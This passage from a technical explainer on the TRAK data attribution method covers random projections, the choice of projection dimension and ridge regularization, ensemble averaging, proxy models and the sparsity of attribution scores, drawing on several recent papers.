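$$\frac{df(z)}{dt} = \sum_{i=1}^n (1-p_i)\,\nabla_\theta f(z_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(z).$$

The same equation holds for each training example, and together these equations determine every output. The equations use the gradients only in dot products, so a projection that preserves those dot products should leave training nearly unchanged.

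### Why the scale of the matrix cancels

With standard normal entries, the projected dot products come out about $k$ times too large. TRAK does not need to correct this. Multiplying $P$ by a constant $c$ multiplies every projected gradient by $c$, and in the kernel score the constants cancel:

$$c\,\phi(z)^\top\left(c^2\,\Phi^\top\Phi\right)^{-1} c\,\phi_i = \phi(z)^\top\left(\Phi^\top\Phi\right)^{-1}\phi_i.$$

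Multiplying the projected gradients by any invertible $k \times k$ matrix also leaves the kernel score unchanged, even if the matrix rotates them or stretches some directions more than others. The score therefore depends only on which $k$-dimensional subspace the projection keeps.

This stops being true with ridge regularization, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ before inverting it. Multiplying $P$ by 10 then has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by 100, so a value of $\lambda$ that works in one program may be wrong in another that scales its projections differently.

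### A matrix too large to store

For a network with 300 million weights and a projection to 1,024 dimensions, $P$ has about 300 billion entries and takes up more than a terabyte. A program could generate $P$ one block at a time, but it would still have to write every block to the graphics processor's memory and read it back, and the processor would spend most of its time waiting for these transfers.

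The code that Park and colleagues released never stores the projection matrix. It computes each coefficient when needed, sometimes more than once, so the only memory traffic is reading the gradients and writing the results. This requires pseudo-random numbers, which a formula generates from a seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce the projection exactly. The coefficients can be normally distributed, or $+1$ and $-1$ with equal probability. The code also splits each gradient into roughly 100 blocks, projects them in parallel and adds up the results.

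This ran more than 200 times faster on their hardware than the block-by-block version, and projecting to up to 80,000 dimensions did not take much longer. Projection time is therefore not the main reason to keep $k$ small.

### Why more dimensions can make the scores worse

On CIFAR-2, the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues found that the LDS rose at first as $k$ grew and then fell, even though a larger $k$ preserves dot products more accurately. The best $k$ was larger for larger ensembles. They suggest that a small projection regularizes the regression, keeping it from fitting its training data too closely, and that past some point losing this effect hurts the scores more than the more accurate dot products help.

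Leverage could explain how this happens. It averages $k/n$ over the training examples, and that ratio varies widely across the settings Park and colleagues used for four datasets. In QNLI, a language model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and ImageNet is a collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

| Dataset | Training examples | $k$ | Average leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.4 |
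| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 0.4 |
| QNLI | 50,000 | 4,000 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet | about 1.3 million | 15,000 | 0.01 |

If each training example's projected gradient is multiplied by its kernel score for an example of interest, the results add up to the projected gradient of the example of interest. Of all the weights that do this, the kernel scores have the smallest sum of squares. In the earlier example with three training examples, the weighted features add up to $\frac{1}{3}(1,0) - \frac{1}{3}(0,1) - \frac{1}{3}(-2,-1) = (1,0)$, the features of the example of interest.

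When $k$ is small, many sets of $n$ weights match the $k$ numbers, and the smallest solution spreads the weight over many related photographs. If $k$ reaches $n$ and the features are independent, there is only one solution. For a training photograph, that solution puts a weight of 1 on the photograph itself and 0 on all the others, so the kernel scores contain no information about how one training example affects another.

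For a test photograph, the weights become large and erratic well before that point. If the projected gradients were independent draws from a normal distribution, the sum of the squared kernel scores would average $k/(n-k-1)$. With $n = 10{,}000$ training examples, this average is 0.25 at $k = 2{,}000$, 0.67 at 4,000, 4 at 8,000 and 100 at 9,900. Most of that growth is noise, in which large positive and negative weights nearly cancel. Averaging over an ensemble removes some of the noise, which is probably why larger ensembles work best with a larger $k$.

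*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) supports this explanation. In its experiments, TRAK with 8,192 dimensions did poorly when $\lambda$ was small, but with a well-chosen $\lambda$ it had a better LDS than TRAK with fewer dimensions. This suggests that the fall Park and colleagues observed came from too little regularization rather than from the extra dimensions. Their version of TRAK has no $\lambda$, so choosing a small $k$ was the only way to regularize it.

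### Dot products and inverses

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma covers dot products, but a TRAK score also involves a matrix inverse. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that preserving dot products does not ensure preserving the inverse.

Suppose there are 5,000 training examples with independent gradients and $k$ is 1,000. The gradients span 5,000 dimensions, so the projection must send some combination of them, $g$, to zero. The exact score of $g$ with itself, $g^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} g$ (with a pseudoinverse if necessary), is positive, but its projected score is zero. The lemma doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the 5,000 gradients and the distances between them, and $g$ may combine thousands of gradients. The matrix inverse depends on all such combinations, and gives the most weight to the directions in which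 the training gradients vary least.

Hu and colleagues then show that, without ridge regularization, $k$ must be at least the rank of the matrix to preserve the scores between all combinations of training gradients. The rank is the number of independent directions among those gradients. If $k$ is smaller, the projection sends some nonzero combinations to zero, so no guarantee such as "within 10 percent of the exact score" can hold for every pair. Once $k$ reaches the rank, a projection with normally distributed entries preserves the scores exactly.

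In a network with more parameters than examples, the rank is usually close to $n$. Preserving the scores exactly therefore takes about 50,000 dimensions for CIFAR-10. At that size, each training example is explained only by itself, so the scores would be of little use.

With ridge regularization, the requirement depends on the effective dimension instead. If $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix, the effective dimension is

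$$d_\lambda = \sum_j \frac{s_j}{s_j + \lambda}.$$

An eigenvalue much larger than $\lambda$ counts as nearly one dimension, and one much smaller than $\lambda$ counts as almost none. Suppose a matrix has eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, and 996 more of 0.001. Its rank is 1,000, but with $\lambda = 1$ its effective dimension is about 3.5.

They prove that a $k$ on the order of $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, and that for some matrices a Gaussian projection needs at least that much. The error is then at most $\varepsilon$ times the geometric mean of the two examples' leverages, computed without ridge or projection. As with plain dot products, this bounds the error relative to the examples themselves, not their score, so noise may still hide a weak connection between two photographs.

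These results apply to training gradients and their linear combinations. The gradient of a test photograph usually also has a part outside their span. The exact score ignores that part, but the projection mixes it with the rest, which adds an error that Hu and colleagues call leakage. Leakage shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, although their bound on it again requires $k$ on the order of the rank.

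Their experiments suggest that leakage is less of a problem than this bound allows. They used 5,000 training examples and 500 test examples in each of three settings: logistic regression and a small network on handwritten digits, and a larger network on CIFAR-2. The eigenvalues fell quickly in all three, so for a moderate $\lambda$ the effective dimension could be far below the rank. The total error, including leakage, began to fall once $k$ was about as large as the effective dimension.

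*SurrogateSHAP* (2026) tested TRAK and a variant, D-TRAK, on image generators, with results that fit this account. The LDS of each method was about the same with 4,096 dimensions as with 32,768, but depended heavily on $\lambda$. If both projection sizes were already well above the effective dimension, the extra dimensions would have preserved little more.

### Errors at each step

Hu and colleagues compare projected scores with exact ones. Tong and colleagues start from the actual leave-one-out effect and trace the error through TRAK's three approximations: linearization, the leave-one-out formula and projection. They keep the curvature weights and the leverage denominator that TRAK drops, and their main theorems do not include the ensemble.

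Their assumptions are much stricter than the conditions under which people use TRAK. They assume that the model has fewer parameters than training examples, and that both numbers are large. They also assume that the examples are drawn independently, and that their labels come from a model of the same form with true parameters $\beta^*$. Finally, they assume that the loss is smooth and curves upward everywhere, with similar curvature in every direction. They show that linear models and networks with one hidden layer can satisfy these conditions.

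They then compare two extremes. In one, the example of interest is the deleted training example itself, and the leave-one-out effect is on the order of $\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2/n$. In the other, the example is independent of the training set, and the effect is about $\lVert\beta^*\rVert/n$. An example's effect on itself is therefore larger by a factor of about $\lVert\beta^*\rVert$, which they expect to be large in a model with many parameters. Between these extremes, if the features of two examples have a correlation of 0.5, the effect is about half of an example's effect on itself, as long as this is well above the level for unrelated examples.

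Linearization causes an error as large as the effect itself, both for an example's effect on itself and for effects between unrelated examples. However, the linearized effects keep the same orders of magnitude, so the gap between the two kinds of effect remains. The leave-one-out formula adds an error that becomes negligible as $n$ grows. Projection shrinks an example's effect on itself more than it shrinks effects between unrelated examples. It multiplies the first by about $k/d$ and the second by about $\sqrt{k/d}$.

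We can explain the two rates with a simplified case in which the curvature is equal in every direction. The exact kernel score is then proportional to the dot product of two gradients, $g_1g'_1 + \dots + g_dg'_d$. Only the subspace that the projection keeps matters, so we can rotate the coordinates to make its axes the first $k$. The projected score is then proportional to the sum of the first $k$ terms. When an example is scored against itself, every term is a square, so the sum keeps about $k/d$ of its value. For unrelated examples, the terms have random signs and mostly cancel. The typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms, so it falls only to about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of its original value. If the projection keeps one direction in a hundred, an example's score with itself shrinks by a factor of about 100, while the typical score between unrelated examples shrinks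 by a factor of about 10. If the first score was originally ten times larger, the two end up about the same size.

To distinguish the two kinds of effect, $k$ must therefore be much larger than $d/\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2$. If one averages the scores of $M$ models, each with its own projection, then $Mk$ must be much larger than this value instead.

Tong and colleagues tested this on simulated data with three classes, 100 features and 200 parameters. They compared the effects of 100 training examples on themselves with 1,000 effects on unrelated examples. The separation ratio in the last column divides the 5th percentile of the first group by the 95th percentile of the second, both in absolute value. A ratio above 1 means that nearly all of the first group exceeds nearly all of the second.

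| Version of the effect | On itself, 5th percentile | On unrelated examples, 95th percentile | Separation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True leave-one-out effect | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| Linearized | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| With the leave-one-out formula | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected, $k = 0.75d$ | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projected, $k = 0.5d$ | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projected, $k = 0.25d$ | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
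| Projected, $k = 0.1d$ | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

Linearization makes the effects more than 1.6 times too large but only slightly reduces the separation between the groups. Reducing $k$ from $0.5d$ to $0.25d$ halves the effects on the examples themselves, as the theory predicts, while the largest unrelated effects fall by only about a third. In this simulation $\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2$ was 100, so the condition required $k$ to be much larger than 2, and even $k = 20$ was too small to separate the groups by this strict measure.

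Another test used real photographs and a very simple model, logistic regression on 200 random combinations of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image. The model has 1,800 parameters and labels 39 percent of test photographs correctly. Each version of the scores ranked the same 100 training photographs by their effect on the model's output for each of 100 test photographs. The linearized scores identified the training photograph that lowered the output most in 74 cases. The projected scores did so in 68 cases with $k = 1{,}350$, in 44 with 900 and in 26 with 450. The overlap between the estimated and true top ten fell from 77 percent with linearization without projection to 34 percent at the smallest $k$, where guessing would give 10 percent. None of the versions got the top ten in the right order for any test photograph.

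The paper's first version, from February 2026, was titled *Imperfect Influence, Preserved Rankings*. Its abstract concluded that TRAK largely preserves the relative ranking of examples, although the introduction said the exact ranking could differ significantly from the true one. The later version, which has a different title, concludes more narrowly that TRAK can distinguish examples with large effects from those with small ones if $k$ is large enough, but does not preserve exact rankings.

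### How small projections can work

For a language model with 300 million parameters, Park and colleagues tested TRAK with 4,000 dimensions, one for every 75,000 parameters. At that ratio, the scaling that Tong and colleagues derive would divide an example's effect on itself by 75,000 but unrelated effects by only about 270. TRAK would work only if $\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2$ were far above 75,000 or the ensemble were very large. Yet scores from small projections predict the results of retraining to a useful degree.

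The most likely reason is that $d$ is the wrong number to compare with $k$ in a real network. Tong and colleagues assume that the curvature is similar in all $d$ directions, which would make every direction dropped by the projection an equal loss. This cannot be true of a network with more parameters than its $n$ training examples, because its gradients span at most $n$ directions. The eigenvalues that Hu and colleagues measured also fall quickly within those directions, so the number that matter may be far smaller than $n$. Tong and colleagues outline a version of their theory for larger models with ridge regularization, which has the same $k/d$ scaling but keeps the assumption about curvature.

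TRAK has no ridge constant, so the guarantee based on effective dimension does not apply to it directly, but a small random projection may act much like one. In the simplified case where curvature is equal in every direction, the projection multiplies each score by $k/d$ on average. A ridge constant chosen to make the effective dimension equal to $k$ multiplies each score by exactly this factor. If this similarity roughly holds when curvature is uneven, the projection mainly suppresses the directions with low curvature and leaves the others almost intact. The scores also vary randomly around their average from one projection to the next. TRAK draws a new projection matrix for each model in the ensemble, so averaging over the models reduces this noise.

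Projected scores approximate an exact formula, which itself only approximates the effect of real retraining. Hu and colleagues study only the error from projection, but the formula's own error can also be large. *Rescaled Influence Functions* reports that when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, influence functions are often imprecise and tend to underestimate the effect of removing data, even for logistic regression. A projection that reproduced such a formula perfectly could therefore still predict retraining badly.

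Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. As $\lambda$ grows, the matrix to be inverted approaches a multiple of the identity, and the scores approach plain dot products between gradients. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, random projection approximately preserves these dot products, so the projection error nearly disappears. But plain dot products predict the results of retraining very poorly, as the version of TRAK without the inverse matrix showed. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a large $\lambda$ made the projected scores most accurate, but an intermediate value usually gave the best LDS.

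They recommend first choosing $\lambda$ by computing the LDS on a small validation set with a large $k$, then calculating the effective dimension for that $\lambda$ and setting $k$ to a multiple of it. The multiple was between 10 and 100 in their experiments, so an effective dimension of 50 would give a $k$ between 500 and 5,000.

Even then, the low-curvature directions remain a problem. Dropping them hardly changes the regularized formula, but Hu and colleagues note that *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* found signs that they may be important for predicting real leave-one-out effects. No current theory covers both errors, so retraining is the only direct check on whether $k$ and $\lambda$ are right for a particular network.

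## Why average over many models, and what exactly is averaged?

A number called the seed determines the random choices in a training run. If two CIFAR-10 classifiers train on the same photographs with different seeds, one might give a test photograph of a dog a margin of 2.2 and the other a margin of 1.4. No training example explains the difference of 0.8, because both networks trained on the same ones.

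The size of this problem depends on the task. The ratio of seed variance to subset variance is 3.43 on CIFAR-10. For language models, Vary and colleagues found median ratios of only 0.19 with BERT on QNLI and 0.39 with GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. If we train one model on a random half of the training data, the seed therefore accounts for about 77 percent of the variance in a typical CIFAR-10 output, 16 percent on QNLI and 28 percent on WikiText-2. The language models probably vary less with the seed because every run starts from the same pretrained parameters.

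A TRAK score computed from one network depends on that network's gradients and probabilities, so it varies with the seed and the random projection. Averaging over $M$ independent models divides this variance by $M$.

### One model or the average model

We can ask two questions about a training photograph. The first is how a newly trained network would behave, on average over seeds, if the photograph were missing. The second is how one particular network would have turned out if the photograph had been missing and every random choice had stayed the same. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, call the second problem single-model data attribution.

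They separate the two by splitting the error of a prediction $g$ for the output $f$ of a retrained model:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g-f)^2\right] = \left(g - \mathbb{E}[f]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

The expectation is over seeds. A better attribution method can shrink the first term, but the second is the same for every method because it comes from differences that the data cannot explain. Fixing the seed makes the second term zero, so a method could in principle predict the output exactly.

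Suppose a photograph's leave-one-out effect is 0.5 with one seed and −0.3 with another. The average is 0.1, but knowing only that average isn't enough to recover either effect. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a perfect single-model method would therefore also give perfect average answers, but that a method can estimate the average perfectly without being accurate for each model.

TRAK's ensemble estimates a training example's average effect across models trained in the same way. If a company wants to know why its one deployed classifier mislabelled a photograph, TRAK's scores describe a typical classifier trained as that one was. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that the LDS has the same limitation, because it tests whether scores suit a model design and training procedure, not whether they explain a specific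 trained model. The LDS is therefore not well suited to evaluating TracIn, which follows a single training run.

### The ensemble formula

Park and colleagues repeat the following steps for each model $m$ from 1 to $M$:

1. Draw a random subset $S_m$ of the training set, usually half of it, and train a network on it with a new seed.
2. Draw a new projection matrix $P_m$ and compute the projected gradients of the example of interest and of all $n$ training examples, including those outside $S_m$.
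3. Compute the kernel score of every training example, and record its loss weight under this network.

They then average the kernel scores and the loss weights separately, and multiply the two averages:

$$\tau_i(z) = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \phi_m(z)^\top\left(\Phi_m^\top\Phi_m\right)^{-1}\phi_{m,i}\right)\times\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(1-p_{m,i}\right)\right).$$

Here $\phi_{m,i}$ is the projected gradient of training example $i$ under model $m$, and $p_{m,i}$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to the example's correct class. A program can process the models one at a time and keep only the two running sums. The last step of TRAK, soft-thresholding, comes after the multiplication.

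### Why not average the gradients?

The parameters of separately trained networks do not correspond to one another, so their gradients should not be averaged, even though averaging them first would leave only one matrix to invert instead of $M$. Suppose a small network has two hidden units, one that responds to fur and one that responds to wheels. With another seed, training might produce the same network with the two units swapped. The outputs would be identical, but every gradient would have its entries in a different order.

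| Photograph | Gradient in network 1 | Gradient in network 2 | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (the example of interest) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Another dog (training) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Truck (training) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In both networks, the dot product is 1 between the two dogs' gradients and 0 between a dog's gradient and the truck's. Averaging the gradients across the networks makes all three photographs look the same. Drawing a new projection matrix for each model causes the same problem even when the networks are identical, because each matrix mixes the parameters differently. Dot products avoid this problem because each is a single number describing how two photographs are related, which means the same thing in every network.

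The averaging could still happen before or after the matrix inverse. Park and colleagues tested averaging the dot products before the inverse on CIFAR-2. They averaged the matrices of dot products between all pairs of examples, extracted features that reproduce the averaged matrix, and put those features into the usual formula. This gave an LDS of 0.120, against 0.499 for the standard method. They conclude that an ensemble of separate kernel models describes the network better than one model with an averaged kernel.

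The inverse may be part of the reason, because it scales down the directions that dominate one network's gradients, and an average over networks mixes those directions together. Averaging first may also undo the regularizing effect of a small projection. With 2,000 dimensions, each model's matrix of dot products has rank at most 2,000, but an average over five models can have rank 10,000, the size of the CIFAR-2 training set. At that rank, the formula attributes the prediction on each training photograph only to that photograph. Park and colleagues did not test either explanation.

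### Why average the two factors separately?

The more obvious choice would be to compute a finished score from each model and average those. Park and colleagues mention numerical stability as their main reason for not doing so, and the difference is large:

| What is averaged on CIFAR-2 ($k = 2{,}000$) | LDS |
|---|---|
| Kernel scores and loss weights, separately | 0.499 |
| Finished scores | 0.416 |
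| Dot products, before the inverse | 0.120 |

A model's finished score is its kernel score multiplied by its loss weight, so averaging finished scores gives more influence to models with larger loss weights. If a training photograph has a loss weight of 0.5 in one of ten models and 0.001 in each of the other nine, the first model has 98 percent of the total weight, and the average is almost as noisy as a single model's score. Averaging the kernel scores and loss weights separately makes all ten kernel scores count equally.

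This could explain why averaging finished scores does little better than the 0.391 obtained without loss weights in the same experiment. The loss weights add information about which photographs matter, but they also keep most models in the ensemble from contributing much.

A single model scored only 0.096 on CIFAR-2, although that experiment appears to have used 4,000 dimensions, probably too many for one model. Park and colleagues report that this score was still higher than that of every earlier gradient-based method they tested.

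The order of averaging also matters when comparing published results. Vary and colleagues divide their models into groups, average the two factors separately within each group, then average the groups' finished scores. A hundred models could form ten groups of ten or a hundred groups of one. The second arrangement averages only finished scores, which did worse on CIFAR-2.

### Why train on random halves?

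A leave-one-out effect depends on what else is in the training set. Park and colleagues train each model on a different subset so that the ensemble approximates an average over many training sets. They connect this to the comparison that Feldman and Zhang made between networks that had seen an example and networks that had not. For random subsets $S'$ of a fixed size,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(z;\theta^\star(S')) \mid z_i \in S'\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(z;\theta^\star(S')) \mid z_i \notin S'\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[f(z;\theta^\star(S'\cup\{z_i\})) - f(z;\theta^\star(S'))\right].$$

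The right-hand side is the expected leave-one-out effect over random subsets. The two sides differ only because adding $z_i$ makes the subset one example larger, a negligible change for subsets of 25,000. Datamodels estimate nearly the same quantity with some regularization, so it is also a sensible target for a method designed to achieve a high LDS.

Random subsets also help with duplicates. Suppose the training set has two copies of a photograph, and having at least one of them raises a margin by 0.4. Deleting just one copy from the full training set changes nothing. Among random halves that contain the first copy, about half lack the second, so the expected effect of each copy is about 0.2, and the two effects add up to the correct total of 0.4. Random subsets help much less with ten copies. The chance that a random half contains none of the other nine is about 1 in 512, so each copy's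 expected effect is less than 0.001.

In TRAK, training on subsets changes the scores of duplicates mainly through the loss weights. Two identical copies have identical gradients, so they always receive the same score. Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.99 if it trained on at least one copy and 0.6 if it trained on neither. If every network trained on the full dataset, the average loss weight would be 0.01. With random halves, a quarter of the networks train on neither copy, which raises the average to about 0.11. If the photograph had no duplicate, half the networks would train without it, and the average would be about 0.21. If the kernel scores are equal, each copy gets about half the score of a photograph without a duplicate, much as the expected effects would suggest.

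### Scoring examples a model never saw

The leave-one-out formula describes removing an example that the model was trained on, so strictly, each model should contribute only to the scores of examples in its own training subset. But Park and colleagues found slightly better results when every model contributed to the scores of all $n$ examples.

We can see why this is reasonable by working out what happens when an unseen example joins the training set. Let $A$ be the curvature of the loss on the model's subset, $x$ the features of the example of interest and $x_i$ those of the new example. Adding it contributes $r_i\,x_i x_i^\top$ to the curvature, and one Newton step changes the output by

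$$x^\top\left(A + r_i\,x_i x_i^\top\right)^{-1}x_i\,(1-p_i) = \frac{x^\top A^{-1}x_i}{1 + r_i h_i}\,(1-p_i), \qquad h_i = x_i^\top A^{-1}x_i.$$

The formula for deleting an example is the same except for a minus sign in the denominator. TRAK drops the denominator, so it would use the same expression in both cases. Including the unseen examples also makes each score an average over $M$ models rather than about $M/2$.

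### When the loss weights vanish

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, left out the loss weights and averaged only the kernel scores. In many of their models, the raw score for the correct class was so large that the computed probability rounded to 1. The loss weight was then 0, so the training example got a score of 0 for every example of interest, whatever its kernel score. They report that dropping the loss weights did not hurt the LDS and often improved it, though in the original ablation on CIFAR-2, dropping them lowered the LDS by about a fifth.

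A difference in how the two groups trained their models may explain this. In Khaddaj and colleagues' algorithm, every model trains on the full dataset, so every model can fit every example almost perfectly. Park and colleagues train each model on a random half of the data, so about half of the models never see a given photograph. Those models usually give it a lower probability, which keeps its average loss weight above zero. That average roughly measures how hard the photograph is to classify from the rest of the data, which is more informative than a weight near zero for every example.

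Khaddaj and colleagues also used some much larger networks, with up to a billion parameters on CIFAR-10, and larger networks may saturate more readily. Neither group tested these explanations separately. A practitioner can easily check how many of the averaged loss weights are close to zero before deciding whether to use them.

### Getting more from each training run

An ensemble of 100 networks takes 100 training runs, so several groups have looked for substitutes that need less computation. How much these save depends on training's share of the total. Training a CIFAR-10 network takes about 25 passes over the data, while TRAK needs each example's gradient only once per model. Large language models are often trained on each text only once. For that case, Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that training takes about 22 percent of the arithmetic operations, computing the gradients another 22 percent,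 and projecting them more than half, assuming texts of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 15,360 projection dimensions. Eliminating training would then save less than a quarter of the computation.

Park and colleagues tried treating several checkpoints from the same run as separate models. On CIFAR-10, they varied the number of independent runs while keeping the total at 100 checkpoints and the projection dimension at 4,000.

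| Independent runs | Checkpoints per run | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.350 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.329 |

Five training runs gave 93 percent of the LDS of 100 runs with a twentieth as much training, but required computing the same number of gradients.

Stopping every run early was less effective. With 100 independent networks and 1,000 dimensions, the LDS was 0.100 after one pass over the data, 0.204 after five, 0.265 after ten and 0.308 after 25. A hundred runs of five passes take 500 passes, whereas five full runs of 25 take 125. The two experiments used different projection dimensions, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but a few complete runs look like a much better use of computation than many short ones.

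In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) used dropout, which switches off a random selection of units, to make extra models from each trained network. For each extra model, they switched off a new random 10 percent of the units in the chosen layers, then computed its gradients and probabilities. They used 5,000 training examples in each experiment. For small networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-2, five trained networks with dropout had a higher LDS than 25 independent networks without it. For a Music Transformer, which generates piano music, one trained network with dropout beat ten independent ones.

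Every dropout variant still needs its own gradients, so using them saves training time but not attribution time. Deng and colleagues therefore also tried using the variants only for the loss weights, which require no gradients, and taking the kernel scores from the original networks. The LDS was similar, and computing the scores took about half as long. The variants' kernel scores therefore seem to have added little, which suggests that much of the benefit of dropout came from better loss weights, perhaps because switching off units makes an overconfident network less certain.

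Their other method uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which fine-tunes a network by training a small set of added parameters while the original ones stay fixed. They trained a Music Transformer on the full dataset for ten passes, then trained several LoRA versions of it for another ten, each on a different random half of the data. One network with three LoRA versions reached about the same LDS as five independent networks, with 78 percent less training time, 61 percent less time to compute the scores, and 80 percent fewer parameters to store.

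### Smaller models as stand-ins

An ensemble describes a training procedure rather than one network, so its members may not need to be the same size as the network of interest. Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores from narrower networks, called proxy models, and tested how well the scores predicted the losses of the largest network. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with proxies 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller. Every stage of TRAK takes less compute with narrow networks, including calculating the gradients and projecting them.

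Those proxies differed from the target mainly in width. Zhang and colleagues also changed the network's design. Their target was ResNet-9, an image classifier with 4.8 million parameters, trained on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-2.

| Proxy model | Parameters relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, same as the target | 1 | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9, wider | 1.57 | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9, smaller | 0.25 | 0.284 |
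| ResNet-9, deeper | 2.28 | 0.277 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| Simple convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 |
| Fully connected network | 0.041 | 0.052 |

They conclude that a proxy should come from the same family of designs as the target, and that matching its size matters less. But a shared family name is not enough. ResNet-18 is also a residual network, a design in which some connections skip over layers, and it has about as many parameters as the deeper ResNet-9, yet it did worse than the simple convolutional network. A larger proxy of the same kind can also do badly. For a six-layer Music Transformer, a three-layer proxy nearly matched the target's own LDS of 0.458, but a nine-layer proxy reached only 0.287.

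Zhang and colleagues then trained the proxies to imitate the target's outputs, a technique called distillation. The outputs became more alike, but the LDS rose or fell by no more than 0.03. Two networks can agree on nearly every photograph and still have very different gradients, which TRAK depends on. Access to a commercial model's answers therefore does little to help attribute its outputs if its design is unknown.

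The most extreme substitute they tried was an untrained network. TRAK scores from randomly initialized networks had an LDS clearly above zero, and larger ensembles did better. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, scores computed before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.182, slightly above the 0.161 of scores computed afterwards. Using either set of scores to choose the best 60 percent of the fine-tuning data led to a lower loss on the evaluation texts than a random selection, and the two sets gave similar results. Pretraining had presumably already formed most of the features that fine-tuning relied on, so scoring before fine-tuning is less likely to work when a model has to learn something very different from what it already knows.

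## Do a few training examples carry most of the effect?

People who use attribution scores usually look only at the ten or twenty highest-scoring training examples. Whether that is enough depends on how the effect is spread over the training set. Scores are sparse if most of them are exactly zero. They are heavy-tailed if a few are far larger than the rest, even if none is zero. A prediction is brittle if removing a few training examples changes it.

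A set of scores can have one of these properties without the others. If 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs each score 0.01 and the rest score zero, the scores are sparse, but none of the thousand stands out. If three photographs score above 1 and the other 49,997 score close to 0.001, the scores are heavy-tailed but not sparse. Brittleness also depends on the prediction's margin. Removing photographs with a combined effect of 1 flips a prediction with a margin of 0.5 but not one with a margin of 5.

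Positive and negative scores can cancel, so the top examples' share of the total effect can be misleading. Suppose four photographs have scores of 0.5, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.35. The total is 0.05, so the first photograph's share would be 1,000 percent. For a single model trained all the way to a minimum, TRAK scores add up to zero, so the share is undefined. Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores gives the first photograph 32 percent, and dividing by the sum of the positive scores gives it 63 percent. Both methods are reasonable, but readers need to know which one a paper used.

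A share also has to be compared with a baseline. If the scores were pure noise, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, the top 1 percent would still make up about 7 percent of the positive total.

### How many scores can be large?

The formula for the kernel score limits how many training examples can have large scores. For one model, the kernel scores between all pairs of training examples form the matrix $K = \Phi(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top$. Multiplying $K$ by itself gives $K$ again, because the factors in the middle cancel. On the diagonal, this means that

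$$\sum_{i=1}^n K_{ji}^2 = K_{jj} = h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the leverage of example $j$. The squared kernel scores for a training photograph therefore add up to its leverage. One of the terms on the left is $h_j^2$, the square of the photograph's score with itself, so $h_j$ cannot be more than 1. A score larger than 0.1 in size adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so at most 100 scores can be that large.

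The limit is stricter for the other photographs. Excluding the photograph's score with itself, the squared scores add up to $h_j - h_j^2$, which is at most 1/4, so no more than 25 other photographs can have a kernel score above 0.1 in absolute value.

The later steps of TRAK preserve these limits, because averaging kernel scores over an ensemble cannot raise the sum of their squares above the average leverage, and the loss weights never exceed 1. For a test photograph, the squared kernel scores add up to $\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z)$, which can exceed 1. If the projected gradients were independent draws from a normal distribution, this sum would average about 0.67 with the CIFAR-10 settings. A sum of that size allows at most 67 scores above 0.1.

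However, this argument doesn't require any score to be large. If a training photograph has a leverage of 0.4, the average for CIFAR-10, the squared scores of the other photographs add up to 0.24. That total could come from twenty-four scores of 0.1 and zeros everywhere else, or from 49,999 scores of about 0.0022. We can find out which is closer to the truth only by measuring. Even if a few effects do stand out, TRAK can identify them only if the projection dimension is large enough, as Tong and colleagues showed.

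### Setting small scores to zero

The last step of TRAK is soft-thresholding, which makes the scores sparse. It moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount $t$ and sets any score that would cross zero to exactly zero:

$$\tau_i \;\to\; \begin{cases} \tau_i - t & \text{if } \tau_i > t, \\ \tau_i + t & \text{if } \tau_i < -t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.1, the scores 0.30, 0.08, −0.05 and −0.20 become 0.20, 0, 0 and −0.10. This also makes the remaining nonzero scores look more unequal. In absolute value, the largest score goes from 1.5 times the second largest to twice the second largest, and from 48 to 67 percent of the total.

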